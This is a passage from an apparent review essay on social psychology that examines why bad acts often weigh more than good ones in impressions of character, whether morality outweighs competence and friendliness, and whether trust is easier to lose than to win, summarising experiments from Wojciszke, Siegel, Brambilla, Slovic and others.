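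*Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* offers another explanation for the difference in size. A lie has a victim, while a slam dunk has few consequences for anyone else, so observers have more reason to react strongly to the lie. The paper also found that participants' feelings were related to their judgments of ability as well as morality, and notes that people pay to watch great athletes and singers. If people respond strongly to revealing acts of either kind, emotion may help produce both effects.

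Diagnosticity within each domain also doesn't explain why judgments of morality and ability affect each other. *'If Immoral Then Unable'* reports four experiments with 1,418 participants. In the first, participants thought of good and bad behaviors related to either morality or ability, then rated each behavior on the other dimension. Immoral behaviors lowered their estimates of ability more than incompetent behaviors lowered their estimates of morality. Participants may treat cheating as evidence of low ability because they believe people cheat when they can't succeed honestly. They may also think worse in every respect of someone they dislike.

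Finally, competence covers traits that differ in scope, which is how often someone must behave in a certain way to keep a reputation for a trait. Kammrath, Ames and Scholer cite research on scope by Gidron, Koehler and Tversky. A mathematician can keep a reputation for brilliance with one famous proof, despite years of failed attempts. But a proofreader has to be careful on nearly every page to be known as careful, and one misspelled name on the cover may outweigh a hundred errors caught inside.

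## When does the negativity effect fail, and is diagnosticity the whole explanation?

The negativity effect in judgments of morality depends heavily on how extreme the acts are, and it can vanish for mild misconduct. If Dana had pushed into a queue instead of claiming a false taxi fare, her help with the move might have made up for it.

The best-known evidence is a 1993 experiment by Bogdan Wojciszke, Hanna Brycz and Peter Borkenau, which Rusconi and colleagues summarize. Participants read about two good and two bad acts, then judged the person's traits and likeability. Those who read about extreme acts, such as returning extra change given by mistake or causing an accident and running away, gave more weight to the bad ones. The imbalance disappeared among participants who read about moderate acts, such as admitting to an examiner that one doesn't know the answer or pushing to the front of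 a long queue. The mild group's ratings in the 2008 Korean study fit the same pattern.

Since most of what people see each other do is mild, this is a large exception.

### What people expect of a fair person

Rusconi and colleagues tested whether the expectations behind Reeder and Brewer's schema hold for ordinary people and ordinary acts. Their basic measure was a subtraction:

R = P(bad act | good person) − P(good act | bad person)

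Under the schema, good people have a narrower range of behavior than bad people, so R should be negative for moral traits, but it was positive in all four of their studies.

In the first study, 48 Italian students estimated these probabilities for 15 pairs of moral traits, and R averaged 5.6 percentage points. R was 7.4 points for the three pairs whose good and bad ends were about equally far from neutral (those for righteous, sincere and fair). The second study asked 52 students how many times out of ten a person would act against a trait, and corrected for how common they thought each kind of behavior was. The third study replaced abstract wording with particular acts. Its 88 participants thought, for instance, that a sincere person would leave out some information more often than an insincere person would tell the truth. In the fourth study, the estimates of 221 Americans and Italians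 showed a gap in the same direction.

The gaps were small, 3 points in the fourth study and about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10 in the third. The third study also used the acts that earlier participants had mentioned most often, so leaving something out may be a milder example of insincerity than telling the truth is of sincerity. But the simple schema requires a wide gap in the opposite direction, and no study found one.

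The table shows how much this matters for the likelihood ratio. The first row reuses the wallet numbers, and the second uses invented probabilities with a gap about as large as the one Rusconi and colleagues found.

| Expectations | Fair person acts unfairly | Unfair person acts fairly | Ratio for an unfair act | Ratio for a fair act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple schema | 5% | 60% | 8 against fairness | About 1.6 in favor |
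| Moderate acts | 35% | 30% | 2 against fairness | About 2.2 in favor |

With the expectations in the second row, an observer who starts from even odds is 68% sure that someone is fair after one fair act, and 67% sure that someone is unfair after one unfair act. That is close to the balance Wojciszke's team found. So the four studies contradict the schema as a description of how people think about moral character in general, but they don't contradict the likelihood ratio explanation, which works with whatever probabilities people hold.

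The schema may still be right about extreme acts. Reeder and Brewer's example was putting razor blades in children's Halloween apples, and Rusconi and colleagues think that probably nobody expects even a moderately moral person to do this.

Their results also suggest why a negativity effect can appear for trait words and vanish for mild acts. If people expect a narrower range of behavior from someone unfair, a reader learns more about what a person will do from the word "unfair" than from "fair". Mellers and colleagues found the same narrowness in how likeable people imagine someone with a bad trait to be. But this narrow range does not make a mildly bad act informative, because someone reading about an act has to infer character from behavior rather than behavior from character. In a later review, *Being honest and acting consistently*, Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2020) treat the type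 of measurement as one of the conditions on which the effect depends, and ask researchers to define diagnosticity more precisely.

### Bad impressions that change quickly

Researchers can't easily match a theft with a kindness that reveals as much about a person's character. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, avoided the problem by showing participants a long series of small choices instead of descriptions of acts. Participants watched two "agents" who could earn money by giving painful electric shocks to a stranger in another room. Each choice was between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. Participants predicted each choice and then learned whether they were right. After every third choice they rated the agent on a scale from "nasty" to "nice", and in most of the studies they also said how unsure they were of the rating.

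The researchers generated the choices from a formula for the value of the more harmful option:

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the agent's harm aversion, which runs from 0 (only money matters) to 1 (only the stranger's pain matters). An agent takes the harmful option when V is above zero, that is, when the money per shock exceeds κ / (1 − κ). The bad agent had a κ of 0.3 and the good agent a κ of 0.7, so the good agent demanded more than five times as much money for each shock. The team matched each choice that was informative about the bad agent with one equally informative about the good agent, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have learned about both at practically the same rate.

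Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, explain the rule that the team used to describe how participants learned:

change in μ ∝ σ × δ

Here μ is the observer's current estimate of the agent's harm aversion, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and δ is the prediction error, or how far the agent's choice departed from what the observer expected. Suppose two observers hold the same estimate and are equally surprised when the agent accepts a small sum to shock someone, but one is twice as uncertain as the other. The more uncertain observer's estimate moves twice as far. Simpler learning models, which multiply the error by a fixed rate, fit the participants' predictions less well.

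Participants were less certain about the bad agent. In the first study, with 38 people in a laboratory, uncertainty averaged 28.6 out of 100 for the bad agent and 20.6 for the good one. Their predictions showed that they also revised their beliefs about the bad agent more readily. A larger online study replicated the result, though the team excluded 87 of its 253 recruits for predicting worse than chance. When other participants predicted how well two basketball players would score, they were about equally certain about the strong player and the weak one.

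No single choice about shocks revealed as much as a theft does, so this result need not contradict the wallet example, in which an observer who has seen a theft is hard to win back. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that taking money to give someone a painful but harmless shock is a fairly mild offense, and that their result may not extend to assault or murder. In a published comment, *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, Todorov (2018) accepts that one immoral act is often enough for people to condemn someone, but that they hold that view less firmly than they hold a good opinion.

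The negativity effect also persisted. In the sixth study, 364 people learned about an agent who then became consistently better or worse. Worsening moved their ratings by 22 points on average, and improvement by only 11. Participants also revised their ratings of initially bad agents more than those of initially good ones, and this difference appeared mainly when the agent improved. The rating scale may explain some of this difference. In the first study, the good agent ended with an average rating of 79 out of 100, which left little room for improvement, while the bad agent ended at 43. A rating of 43 also suggests that participants saw the "bad" agent as a borderline case, and people may well be less sure about borderline cases than clear ones.

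### Rival explanations

Siegel and colleagues favor an explanation based on threat, in which watching people who might do harm causes arousal, which makes beliefs less certain and so quicker to change. Rusconi and colleagues also appeal to danger. They propose that people protect themselves by assuming that even a fair person may act unfairly, because being treated unfairly when they expected fairness is worse than the reverse.

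Rusconi and colleagues think self-protection leads people to treat an immoral disposition as stable, while Siegel and colleagues think threat keeps a bad impression open to revision. A threat theory can explain either result unless it specifies when each should happen.

Self-protection can also change what people do without changing what they believe. Suppose that lending to an honest neighbor gains the lender 1 and lending to a dishonest one loses 9. Lending is then worthwhile only if the lender is more than 90% sure that the neighbor is honest. A lender who is 80% sure should refuse, and the refusal will look like a low opinion of the neighbor even though the opinion is quite good. Diagnosticity concerns only the lender's 80% estimate. The threat account also predicts that the same act, with the same likelihood ratio, will count for more with people it could hurt.

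If the negativity effect is self-protective, its size may also differ between perceivers. People vary in self-construal, which is whether they define themselves mainly as separate individuals or mainly through their relationships. Those who define themselves mainly through relationships have more to lose from a disloyal friend, so they might show a larger effect. Diagnosticity gives no reason to expect this unless self-construal also affects how often people think loyal friends behave badly.

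The threat account also predicts that a bad character will make people less certain about unrelated traits. Siegel and colleagues tested this with agents who differed in harm aversion but were equally good at basketball. Participants were more uncertain about the bad agent's basketball ability, and the difference was real but very small (28.9 points versus 27.3 for the good agent). Diagnosticity does not predict this difference, because willingness to shock a stranger should be little evidence of how well someone plays.

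Impressions of good agents may have been steadier for reasons other than threat. In *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, Story, Smith and colleagues (2023) suggest that observers sometimes categorize a person as all good or all bad, then attribute any conflicting behavior to circumstances. They found that a background belief that other people are good could explain why healthy participants form firmer impressions of kind agents. On this account, good impressions are unusually firm, and bad ones change at a more ordinary rate. Participants with borderline personality disorder, which often involves swings between idealizing and devaluing people, used the categories more strongly and more evenly for good and bad.

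If people believe that others are generally good, bad behavior would also surprise them, so the negativity effect could again come from rare acts counting for more. Siegel and colleagues asked 30 people to predict what most others would choose in the shock task. Their answers implied an average κ of 0.445, slightly closer to the bad agent than to the good one and not reliably different from the midpoint. People in this setting therefore do not seem to have thought of the bad agent as the more unusual one, although 30 people is a small sample for settling the question.

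#### Avoiding people who make a bad impression

Threat and diagnosticity both concern what happens in the perceiver's head. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, shows that an asymmetry can arise even if perceivers weigh every experience equally, because they choose whom to meet again. Someone who makes a good impression gets another chance to confirm or correct it, but someone who makes a bad impression may not.

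Suppose every new colleague is pleasant at half of all lunches (+1) and unpleasant at the other half (−1), and each person's impression of a colleague is the plain average of their lunches together so far. Everyone has one lunch with a new colleague, and only those who enjoyed it have a second.

| First lunch | Second lunch | Share of observers | Final impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | None | 50% | −1 |
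| Pleasant | Unpleasant | 25% | 0 |
| Pleasant | Pleasant | 25% | +1 |

The average impression is −0.25, although the colleagues are neutral on average and nobody gave a bad lunch extra weight. If everyone had to attend the second lunch, the average would be 0.

The sampling account therefore predicts that the asymmetry depends on whether people can avoid each other. Bad impressions should last longest when they can, and should get corrected when people meet anyway, as neighbors and teammates do. Denrell uses this to explain why people judge those near them more favorably and groups they seldom meet more negatively. Diagnosticity predicts neither pattern unless proximity changes people's beliefs about how good and bad people behave.

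Avoidance may also reconcile the shock experiments with everyday experience. Siegel's participants had to keep watching the bad agent, so they kept getting evidence that could change their minds. Outside the laboratory, many would have walked away after a few choices. Their bad impression, though easy to revise, would then have lasted because they saw no new evidence.

But avoidance can't explain the negativity effect in experiments where everyone reads the same descriptions, and these experiments supply most of the evidence for the effect. It also doesn't easily explain why the effect differs between traits. Kammrath and colleagues studied impressions among college roommates, who see each other often even if they would rather not, and also ran an experiment on how impressions change. A little contrary evidence was enough to overturn good first impressions of some traits, but impressions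 of extraversion and of openness, meaning curiosity and imagination, showed hardly any negativity effect. A student who avoids a roommate misses evidence about all of the roommate's traits, so avoidance alone doesn't explain the difference.

#### The similarity of good things

Christian Unkelbach, Hans Alves and Alex Koch trace many differences between good and bad to the information people encounter. They argue that good things are more common than bad ones and more alike. One reason for the similarity is that a desirable quality often lies between two faults. A good manager is neither timid nor overbearing, and those two failings have little else in common. Psychologists call this an information-ecology account because it attributes the asymmetry to the environment and does not require people to be especially sensitive to the negative.

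If good acts are more alike than bad ones, a second good act usually adds less new information than a second bad act. The account therefore predicts that the negativity effect will shrink if an experimenter makes the good acts as varied as the bad ones, even if each act alone separates good people from bad ones just as well as before. It also predicts asymmetries in tasks that involve no judgment of character, such as telling similar words or pictures apart.

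Some evidence supports the idea that variety matters. In *Diagnosticity in Personnel Selection*, Prager reports experiments in which participants formed impressions of people and groups from trait words. The number of words they needed and the strength of their final impression depended on how similar the words were to one another, how extreme they were, and whether they were positive or negative.

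Similarity is partly a matter of diagnosticity, because closely similar acts, like the wallets returned under a security camera, are often not independent evidence. Repetition also doesn't explain a case like Dana's, with one good act and one bad, because neither repeats an earlier act. Competence is even harder for this account to explain. There are usually more ways to fail at a difficult task than to succeed at it, so failures should be more varied and informative, yet successes tend to count for more.

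### Impressions over several days

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. Li, Daunizeau and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, followed people's impressions for six days on a phone app. The participants, who lived in Britain and had experience as managers, received a few facts each day about an imaginary employee and a vacation house, and rated both from 1 to 100. Facts that contradicted the initial impression counted for more than facts that agreed with it. The researchers call this contrast bias, and had expected the opposite, confirmation bias.

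The second study, with 97 participants, gives the clearer test. In one condition, participants read three facts a day about each target. The facts were all good for the first two days, then shifted gradually until they were all bad for the last two. The other condition reversed the order. By the sixth day, everybody had read nine good facts and nine bad ones about each target, so an ideal observer who weighed them equally would have ended at the same point in both conditions.

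Participants who started with good news gave bad facts more weight than good ones, and those who started with bad news did the reverse. The average departure from equal weighting was larger after a good start (1.0 standard deviation) than after a bad one (0.68), so there was some negativity effect in addition to the contrast with the starting news. In the best-fitting model, people changed their rating only when the balance of good and bad facts changed from one day to the next.

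The wallet calculation rules out this kind of order effect. Li and colleagues also tested a model in which people give more weight to whatever they read last, and it fit much less well. They explain contrast bias by surprise, which draws attention to a fact and makes it seem more telling. In the second study, they found no reliable difference between the employee and the house. A house has no character to infer, so beliefs about how honest and dishonest people behave can't be the cause there.

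These results call for caution. The team built its broader set of models after the planned ones failed to fit the first study's ratings, although the second study then produced the same pattern. The first study found a stronger bias for the employee than for the house, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the employee who was meant to seem good made a slightly poor impression on the first day. Finally, most of the employee's bad acts were moral offenses, so good facts might count for more than bad ones if they showed only how competent the employee was.

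### Diagnostic of what?

One answer to these exceptions is that an act's diagnosticity can vary. Ziegler, McCaughey and Fiedler (2026), in *Flexible diagnosticity in person impression formation*, define diagnosticity in terms of likelihoods, so it depends on the question the observer is trying to answer and on how people in that situation usually behave.

Suppose a job applicant haggles hard over her travel expenses. If 60% of good negotiators and 20% of poor ones would do this, the ratio is 3, which favors hiring her as a negotiator. If 20% of good counselors and 20% of poor ones would do it, the ratio is 1, and an employer hiring a counselor should ignore the haggling. The first experiment by Ziegler and colleagues varied the job profile in this way. Facts relevant to the job had more effect than irrelevant ones on participants' judgments and on how they gathered information.

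In two further experiments, participants judged people described as psychotherapy patients. The researchers varied whether participants expected good or bad behavior from this group in two broad areas, agency (drive and ability) and communion (warmth and concern for others). Participants made their strongest judgments when a patient departed from those expectations in a diagnostic way. So when people expect coldness, a warm act can stand out more than a cold one.

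If the relevant probabilities can change with the question, the group and the setting, a researcher can nearly always find a set that fits the result afterward. The diagnosticity theory can be proved wrong only if someone measures people's expectations first and then uses them to predict their impressions, as Skowronski and Carlston did. In the shock task, researchers don't have to guess at the expectations because the design made the two agents equally informative, and diagnosticity doesn't explain the difference in certainty found there.

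Diagnosticity explains better than its rivals why bad acts count for more in some judgments and good acts in others. The reversal for competence, where good performances count for more, is evidence against the threat and avoidance accounts as well as against any uniform bias, since people can drop an incompetent plumber as easily as a dishonest one. Neither account predicts that pushing into a queue will count for no more than a small courtesy, or that the same fact will matter for one job and not for another. Diagnosticity predicts all of these results because it holds that an act's weight depends on who else would have done the same thing.

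## Does moral character matter more than competence or friendliness?

Dana's dishonest taxi claim counted for more than her friendly help with the move, and there are two possible reasons. Bad acts may outweigh good ones, or honesty may matter more than friendliness, whether the information is good or bad. The second idea, called moral primacy, can be true without the first. The table shows how many points each fact about a person adds to two invented raters' impressions.

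| Rater | Honest | Dishonest | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity effect only | +1 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Moral primacy only | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

Both raters give −1 to someone friendly but dishonest, so a case like Dana's can't separate the two ideas. Separating them takes someone honest but unfriendly, who gets −1 from the first rater and +1 from the second.

### From two dimensions to three

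For decades, most psychologists thought that people judge each other on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Solomon Asch found in 1946 that adding "warm" rather than "cold" to a list of someone's traits made people think the person was wiser, more altruistic and better-looking. In 1968, Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan asked participants to sort 64 traits into groups that tend to occur in the same person. The results fitted a map with two axes, one running from bad to good social qualities and the other from bad to good intellectual qualities.

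In this model, warmth indicates whether someone means well, and competence indicates whether they can carry out their intentions. Goodwin (2015) objects that researchers measured warmth inconsistently. Some included sincerity and tolerance, while others used only traits such as friendliness and sociability. A person's morality and sociability can differ widely. Goodwin's examples are the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was highly principled but severe with his students, and L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, who was charming but of dubious character.

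The confusion also affected early evidence for moral primacy. Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues (2012) note in *You want to give a good impression?* that studies meant to measure morality often included traits such as "cheerful". Some of the importance attributed to morality may therefore have been due to sociability.

Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, directly tested the two-dimensional model of warmth and competence. Participants in two studies (507 and 414 people) rated acquaintances on 18 traits. The team used factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Morality, sociability and competence formed three separate groups, and a model with only two groups fitted the ratings poorly. When the team forced the analysis to produce two groups, morality tended to join competence rather than sociability, contrary to the two-dimensional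 model's prediction.

### The size of morality's advantage

Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014) compared morality with warmth in seven studies, reported in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*. They first had people rate how useful each of 170 traits was for judging morality, warmth and ability. They used these ratings to pick out traits that mainly concern morality, such as "honest" and "fair", traits that mainly concern warmth, such as "sociable" and "funny", and traits that concern both, such as "kind".

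Participants then rated people they knew, or American presidents, on these traits and gave an overall impression. After the team removed the overlap between the two sets of ratings, the purely moral traits explained almost eight times as much of the variation in impressions as the purely warm ones. Competence traits added little, except in ratings of presidents. These figures can't show whether the traits shaped the impressions, because someone who dislikes a former boss may call him dishonest for that reason.

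The team's experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose the traits. Participants read descriptions of people in 12 roles, including surgeon, close friend and store cashier. Moral traits had more influence than warm ones in three quarters of the roles and about equal influence in the rest. The difference was greater in roles participants considered more important.

The last study used 235 obituaries from the *New York Times*. Some readers rated what each obituary revealed about the person's morality, warmth and competence, and others gave their overall impression of the person. Moral information explained more than two and a half times as much of the variation in overall impressions as warmth did, though all three made a separate contribution.

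Brambilla and colleagues extended the comparison to groups and added competence. In their first experiment, 105 Italian students imagined that the Ortandesi, an invented ethnic group, would soon immigrate to Italy. Each student learned that the group was high or low in three traits from a single dimension. For morality, the traits were honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness. The students then rated their impression of the group from 1 to 7.

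| Dimension | Group high in it | Group low in it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 5.58 | 1.94 | 3.64 |
| Sociability | 4.88 | 3.56 | 1.32 |
| Competence | 4.73 | 3.30 | 1.43 |

The difference for morality is more than two and a half times either of the others, as moral primacy predicts. The ratings are also weak evidence of a negativity effect, but only for morality. Ratings were 2.06 points below the scale's midpoint of 4 for the immoral group and 1.58 above it for the moral group. For sociability, the good description moved ratings farther from the midpoint than the bad one did. But the experiment had no neutral description, so students may not have started at the midpoint.

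In the second experiment, 112 students learned about all three dimensions at once. Morality changed their ratings by 2.13 points, competence by 0.95 and sociability by 0.79.

### Threat as an explanation

Brambilla and colleagues proposed that morality matters most because people want to know whether others are dangerous. In their third experiment, 86 students also rated how much the Ortandesi threatened Italians, their culture and their economy. They rated an immoral group as more threatening than a moral one (3.70 against 2.76 out of 7), while sociability and competence made no reliable difference.

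The team then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. The standardized effect of morality on impressions fell from 0.37 to 0.18 when the analysis accounted for threat, and was no longer statistically reliable.

The evidence that threat changed the students' impressions is at most suggestive. The researchers varied the group's morality but measured threat without varying it, so their analysis can't show that threat was a cause. They also measured impressions partly by asking about hostility and suspicion, which are hard to separate from feeling threatened. They acknowledge that a story about immigration may have made the students think about threat.

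Even if threat explains why moral character matters more than competence or friendliness, it doesn't necessarily explain why bad acts count for more than good ones. People who want to know whether a stranger is dangerous have reason to care about evidence of good character as well as bad.

### When skill and charm count against someone

Landy and colleagues give each dimension a different job. Morality indicates what a person is trying to do, competence indicates whether they can do it, and sociability indicates whether they can get others to help. A simple formula shows what follows:

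expected effect on others = intention × effectiveness

Suppose we multiply a person's intention, +1 for a benefactor and −1 for a swindler, by their effectiveness, 0.9 if they are capable and 0.3 if they are clumsy. The capable benefactor scores +0.9 and the clumsy one +0.3, but the capable swindler scores −0.9 and the clumsy one only −0.3. Skill raises the benefactor's score and lowers the swindler's, while good intentions raise the score at either level of skill. In the weighted average from Anderson's work, by contrast, a good trait always improves a bad impression.

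Wojciszke, Bazinska and Jaworski found in 1998 that people judged an immoral person more harshly if that person was competent. But the competent characters in their stories also succeeded. One stopped to help a woman whose car had broken down and got it going with an ingenious trick, while his incompetent counterpart failed to fix it. Participants may have been reacting to the outcome rather than the skill, so Landy and colleagues left success out of the descriptions in five experiments.

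| Participants | What they judged | Effect of friendliness and competence on an immoral person |
|---|---|---|
| 99 students | Their impression of someone described by two traits | Improved the impression, but less than for a moral person |
| 640 people online | Their impression of characters pursuing a goal | Improved it much less than for a moral person |
| 113 students | Which traits they would prefer the person to have | They preferred the person unfriendly and incompetent |
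| 225 people online | How new traits would change their impression of "Mike" | Friendliness made a very immoral Mike look worse, and competence did so only marginally |
| 250 people online | How new traits would change their impression of a very moral or immoral person | No reliable effect |

The results support the claim that friendliness and competence count for less in an immoral person. They only partly support the stronger claim that these traits make an immoral person look worse. That effect appeared when participants said what they would prefer or predicted how their impression would change. When they simply gave an impression, they still saw an immoral person slightly more favorably if that person was competent or friendly.

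The effect also depends on how immoral the person is. Friendliness and competence slightly improved impressions of Mike when he was only mildly immoral. When he was very immoral, he looked worse if he was friendly, but also if he was unfriendly or incompetent, which the formula doesn't predict. In the last experiment, learning that a dishonest person was compassionate, or that an uncompassionate person was honest, improved impressions, so participants were willing to give a bad person credit for some good traits.

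### From bad character to low ability

Participants in those experiments were told how competent the person was. When people have to judge competence for themselves, they tend to assume that immoral people are less competent. Dana's colleagues, for example, may think less of her work once they hear about the false taxi claim.

Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, examined whether moral behavior affects judgments of competence in six studies with 1,567 participants. In a pilot study, they asked 98 people whether private misconduct, such as cheating on a spouse, would help them judge how good someone was at a job, and 82% answered no in all three cases they considered. Yet when other participants rated job competence, they gave people who had committed the same kinds of misconduct 4.57 out of 10, compared with 7.40 for people who had behaved morally. People who had failed to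 learn a skill unrelated to the job, such as swimming, got 6.29, so an affair or a theft harmed a professional reputation more than that failure did.

Immoral acts can lower judgments of a person's competence more than moral acts raise them. In a laboratory study, 150 students read about an earlier participant who had cheated to win a prize, had passed up a chance to cheat, or had done neither as far as they knew. On a 7-point scale of competence as a student and employee, they rated the cheat at 4.13, the honest participant at 5.18 and the unknown one at 5.14, so honesty barely raised the rating. Stellar and Willer point out that declining to cheat may not be a strongly moral act, so the two acts may not have been equally extreme.

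Part of this may be a halo effect, in which a good or bad opinion of someone spreads to all their qualities. But the cheat still seemed less competent after Stellar and Willer controlled for how much participants liked him. They propose that people take immoral acts as a sign of low social intelligence, a poor grasp of other people and social rules. In their final study, describing someone as highly socially intelligent removed the effect of immorality on judged competence.

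Other results fit this explanation less well. It implies that immorality should lower expectations more for group work than for solitary work. But participants expected a man who had kept all the money in a trust game to do worse at building a tower, whether he worked with others or alone. In another study, social intelligence no longer reliably explained the effect once the analysis included general intelligence.

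*'If Immoral Then Unable'* reports that immoral acts lowered judgments of ability more than incompetent acts lowered judgments of morality, while good behavior showed no such imbalance. Two further experiments found a stronger imbalance for extreme acts than for moderate ones. In the last experiment, immoral acts seemed more threatening than incompetent ones, which partly explained the imbalance. Feeling threatened is an odd reason to think someone incapable, though, because a capable swindler is more dangerous than a clumsy one. People who dismiss a dishonest person as inept may underestimate the danger.

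### Judging others and judging oneself

Moral primacy concerns judgments of other people, and Wojciszke argued that people judge themselves mainly by competence. In work published in 1994, he used actions that people could interpret in either moral or practical terms. Participants who took the actor's point of view tended to see competence or incompetence, while those who took an observer's tended to see morality or immorality. A student who slips answers to a friend during an exam may think about how neatly she did it, while a classmate thinks about the cheating.

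One explanation is that each quality matters most to the people it helps or harms. Much of the harm from dishonesty falls on other people, while skills help the people who have them reach their own goals.

People's high opinion of their own morality may also contribute. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter that defends moral primacy, cites a finding that even prisoners convicted of violent crimes consider themselves highly moral. If nearly everyone is sure they are moral, differences in self-rated morality can't explain much of why some people have higher self-esteem than others. Competence may then predict self-esteem better than morality does, even among people who care more about being good.

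### Relationships, goals and the choice of traits

How much competence matters depends on the relationship. In a 1992 study by Peeters, people wanted their friends to be practical and industrious and their enemies not to be, but they wanted both to be trustworthy. That supports moral primacy, since only the value of competence changed. The experiments with 12 roles compared morality with warmth, so they can't show whether a patient would choose an honest surgeon over a skilled one.

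Melnikoff and Bailey raised a more serious objection in 2018, arguing that people value morality only when it serves their goals. In one experiment, participants acting as prosecutors preferred a merciless juror to a merciful one. In another, participants choosing a spy for their own side preferred and liked a dishonest one, even though they generally considered an honest spy more moral.

*Moral Character* replies that participants in both experiments would still have preferred the merciful juror or the honest spy as a friend. On this view, a goal can change whom people want for a task without changing their overall impression of that person. The chapter does drop the earlier claim by Landy and colleagues that moral traits are always positive. It holds instead that the value of moral traits doesn't depend on the person's other traits, and that they almost always improve an overall impression.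 But friendship has its own goals, which honesty serves well, so a preference for honest friends doesn't show what people would think of honesty apart from any goal.

The answer also depends on which moral traits researchers choose. Dedication is usually a virtue, but a dedicated Nazi seems worse than an ordinary one. Piazza and colleagues concluded in 2014 that traits such as dedication make a bad person worse, whereas honesty and kindness are good in anyone. Royzman and Hagan replied that people assume the dedicated Nazi is dedicated to Nazism but the kind Nazi is kind to everybody. When Royzman and Hagan specified that the kind Nazi was kind to other Nazis, his kindness counted against him too.

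Finally, a dimension can seem important because researchers chose more extreme examples of it. If dishonesty is a worse fault than unfriendliness, it will lower an impression more even when raters give both dimensions equal weight. Brambilla and colleagues tried to prevent this by having 41 other students rate how favorable the traits were, and found no reliable difference between the three dimensions. But even if "honest" and "friendly" are equally favorable, a lack of honesty may be worse than a lack of friendliness. In their first experiment, the moral group's advantage over the sociable group was 0.70 points, while the immoral group's disadvantage against the unsociable group was 1.62. Part of what looks like moral primacy may therefore be a negativity effect, or a result of comparing a serious fault with a minor one.

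## Is trust easier to lose than to win?

For years Dana's manager paid her taxi claims without checking them. After the false one he will probably ask for receipts, and a month of honest claims may not persuade him to stop. He is deciding how far to trust her, meaning how far to rely on her when she could let him down. In 1993 Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, a claim called the trust asymmetry principle.

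The claim that trust is easier to lose than to win is partly a practical warning. Someone who runs a hospital or a factory wants to know whether the bad events that actually happen will reduce trust more than the good ones increase it. Bad events might do so simply because they are bigger, which alone would not be a negativity effect.

### News about a nuclear plant

Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant, 26 good and 19 bad. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and how strongly, on a 7-point scale. Falsified records lowered trust most, followed by employees being drunk on the job. Of the bad items, the plant giving nothing to local charities lowered trust least. Among the good items, a local board with authority to close the plant raised trust most, and gifts to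 charity raised it least.

Slovic reported only how many students chose the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a reanalysis that used every answer. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07, so the average bad item had about one and a half times the effect of the average good one. The items varied, however, and some of the bad ones had little effect. The students were also predicting how they would react to news, and people don't always do this accurately.

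### Why trust might be fragile

Slovic thought that bad events are easier to see than good ones. An accident or a lie happens at a definite time, while good management mostly consists of nothing going wrong, and it is hard to count the good events in a day of safe operation. This may explain much about how companies lose trust in practice. It explains less about the students' answers, because they read the good and bad news in the same form.

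He also thought that bad events carry more weight once people know about them. Cue diagnosticity would explain this, because a badly run plant may keep good records some of the time, but a well-run one hardly ever falsifies them.

Another of his reasons was that people find bad news more credible. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, tested this in three studies. People trusted research more when it found a health risk than when it found little risk, whether or not the source was credible. Their confidence in a result also rose with the size of the risk it indicated. They had more confidence in animal tests suggesting a food additive was harmful than in tests suggesting it was harmless.

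Some of that extra confidence is reasonable. Suppose a small animal study detects a harmful additive 40% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5% of the time. If half of the additives it tests are harmful, a finding of harm will be right 89% of the time and a clean result only 61% of the time, because a study this small misses 60% of harmful additives. Participants may therefore have responded to how reliable a finding was rather than how unwelcome it was.

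White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, separated these possibilities in an experiment on food additives with 235 people. They varied whether a message reported a definite or null finding and whether the news was good or bad. People still trusted the bad news more, so the difference between definite and null findings can't be the whole explanation. But only people who already had a negative attitude distrusted the good news.

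Finally, Slovic argued that distrust feeds itself. People avoid a colleague they distrust, for example, and so have fewer chances to see that colleague act well. Distrust also affects how people interpret the news they do hear. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) examined this in two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food supply. People who already distrusted an industry still trusted it less than others did after hearing good news. In the nuclear survey, they also saw the good news as less positive and judged bad news more informative than good.

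Experiments with money offer some further support. In a trust game, an investor sends money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to send back. If the two play repeatedly, changes in the investment show whether trust is growing. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) pooled 68 studies with 8,285 participants and found that the share the partner returned had by far the largest effect on trust. In the 13 studies that manipulated the partner's moral reputation, this effect was only about a third of its usual size when the reputation was bad. The paper estimates that a partner who returns 50% instead of 10% normally gains 1.3 standard deviations of trust over the game, but less than 0.5 with a bad reputation. A good reputation did not weaken the effect in this way.

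This result may instead arise because investors had little to learn about partners with bad reputations. Nearly all the partners returned half the money or less, so those with bad reputations may have behaved much as investors expected. The effect also disappeared when the team included every kind of prior information about partners, such as their nationality. The analysis fitted a straight line to the return rate, so it can't show whether trust falls faster than it rises.

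### The influence of prior beliefs

Many people already dislike nuclear power, so bad news about a plant fits their view. If confirmation bias makes them more likely to accept it, Slovic's finding that bad news affects trust more than good news may have little to do with the news being bad.

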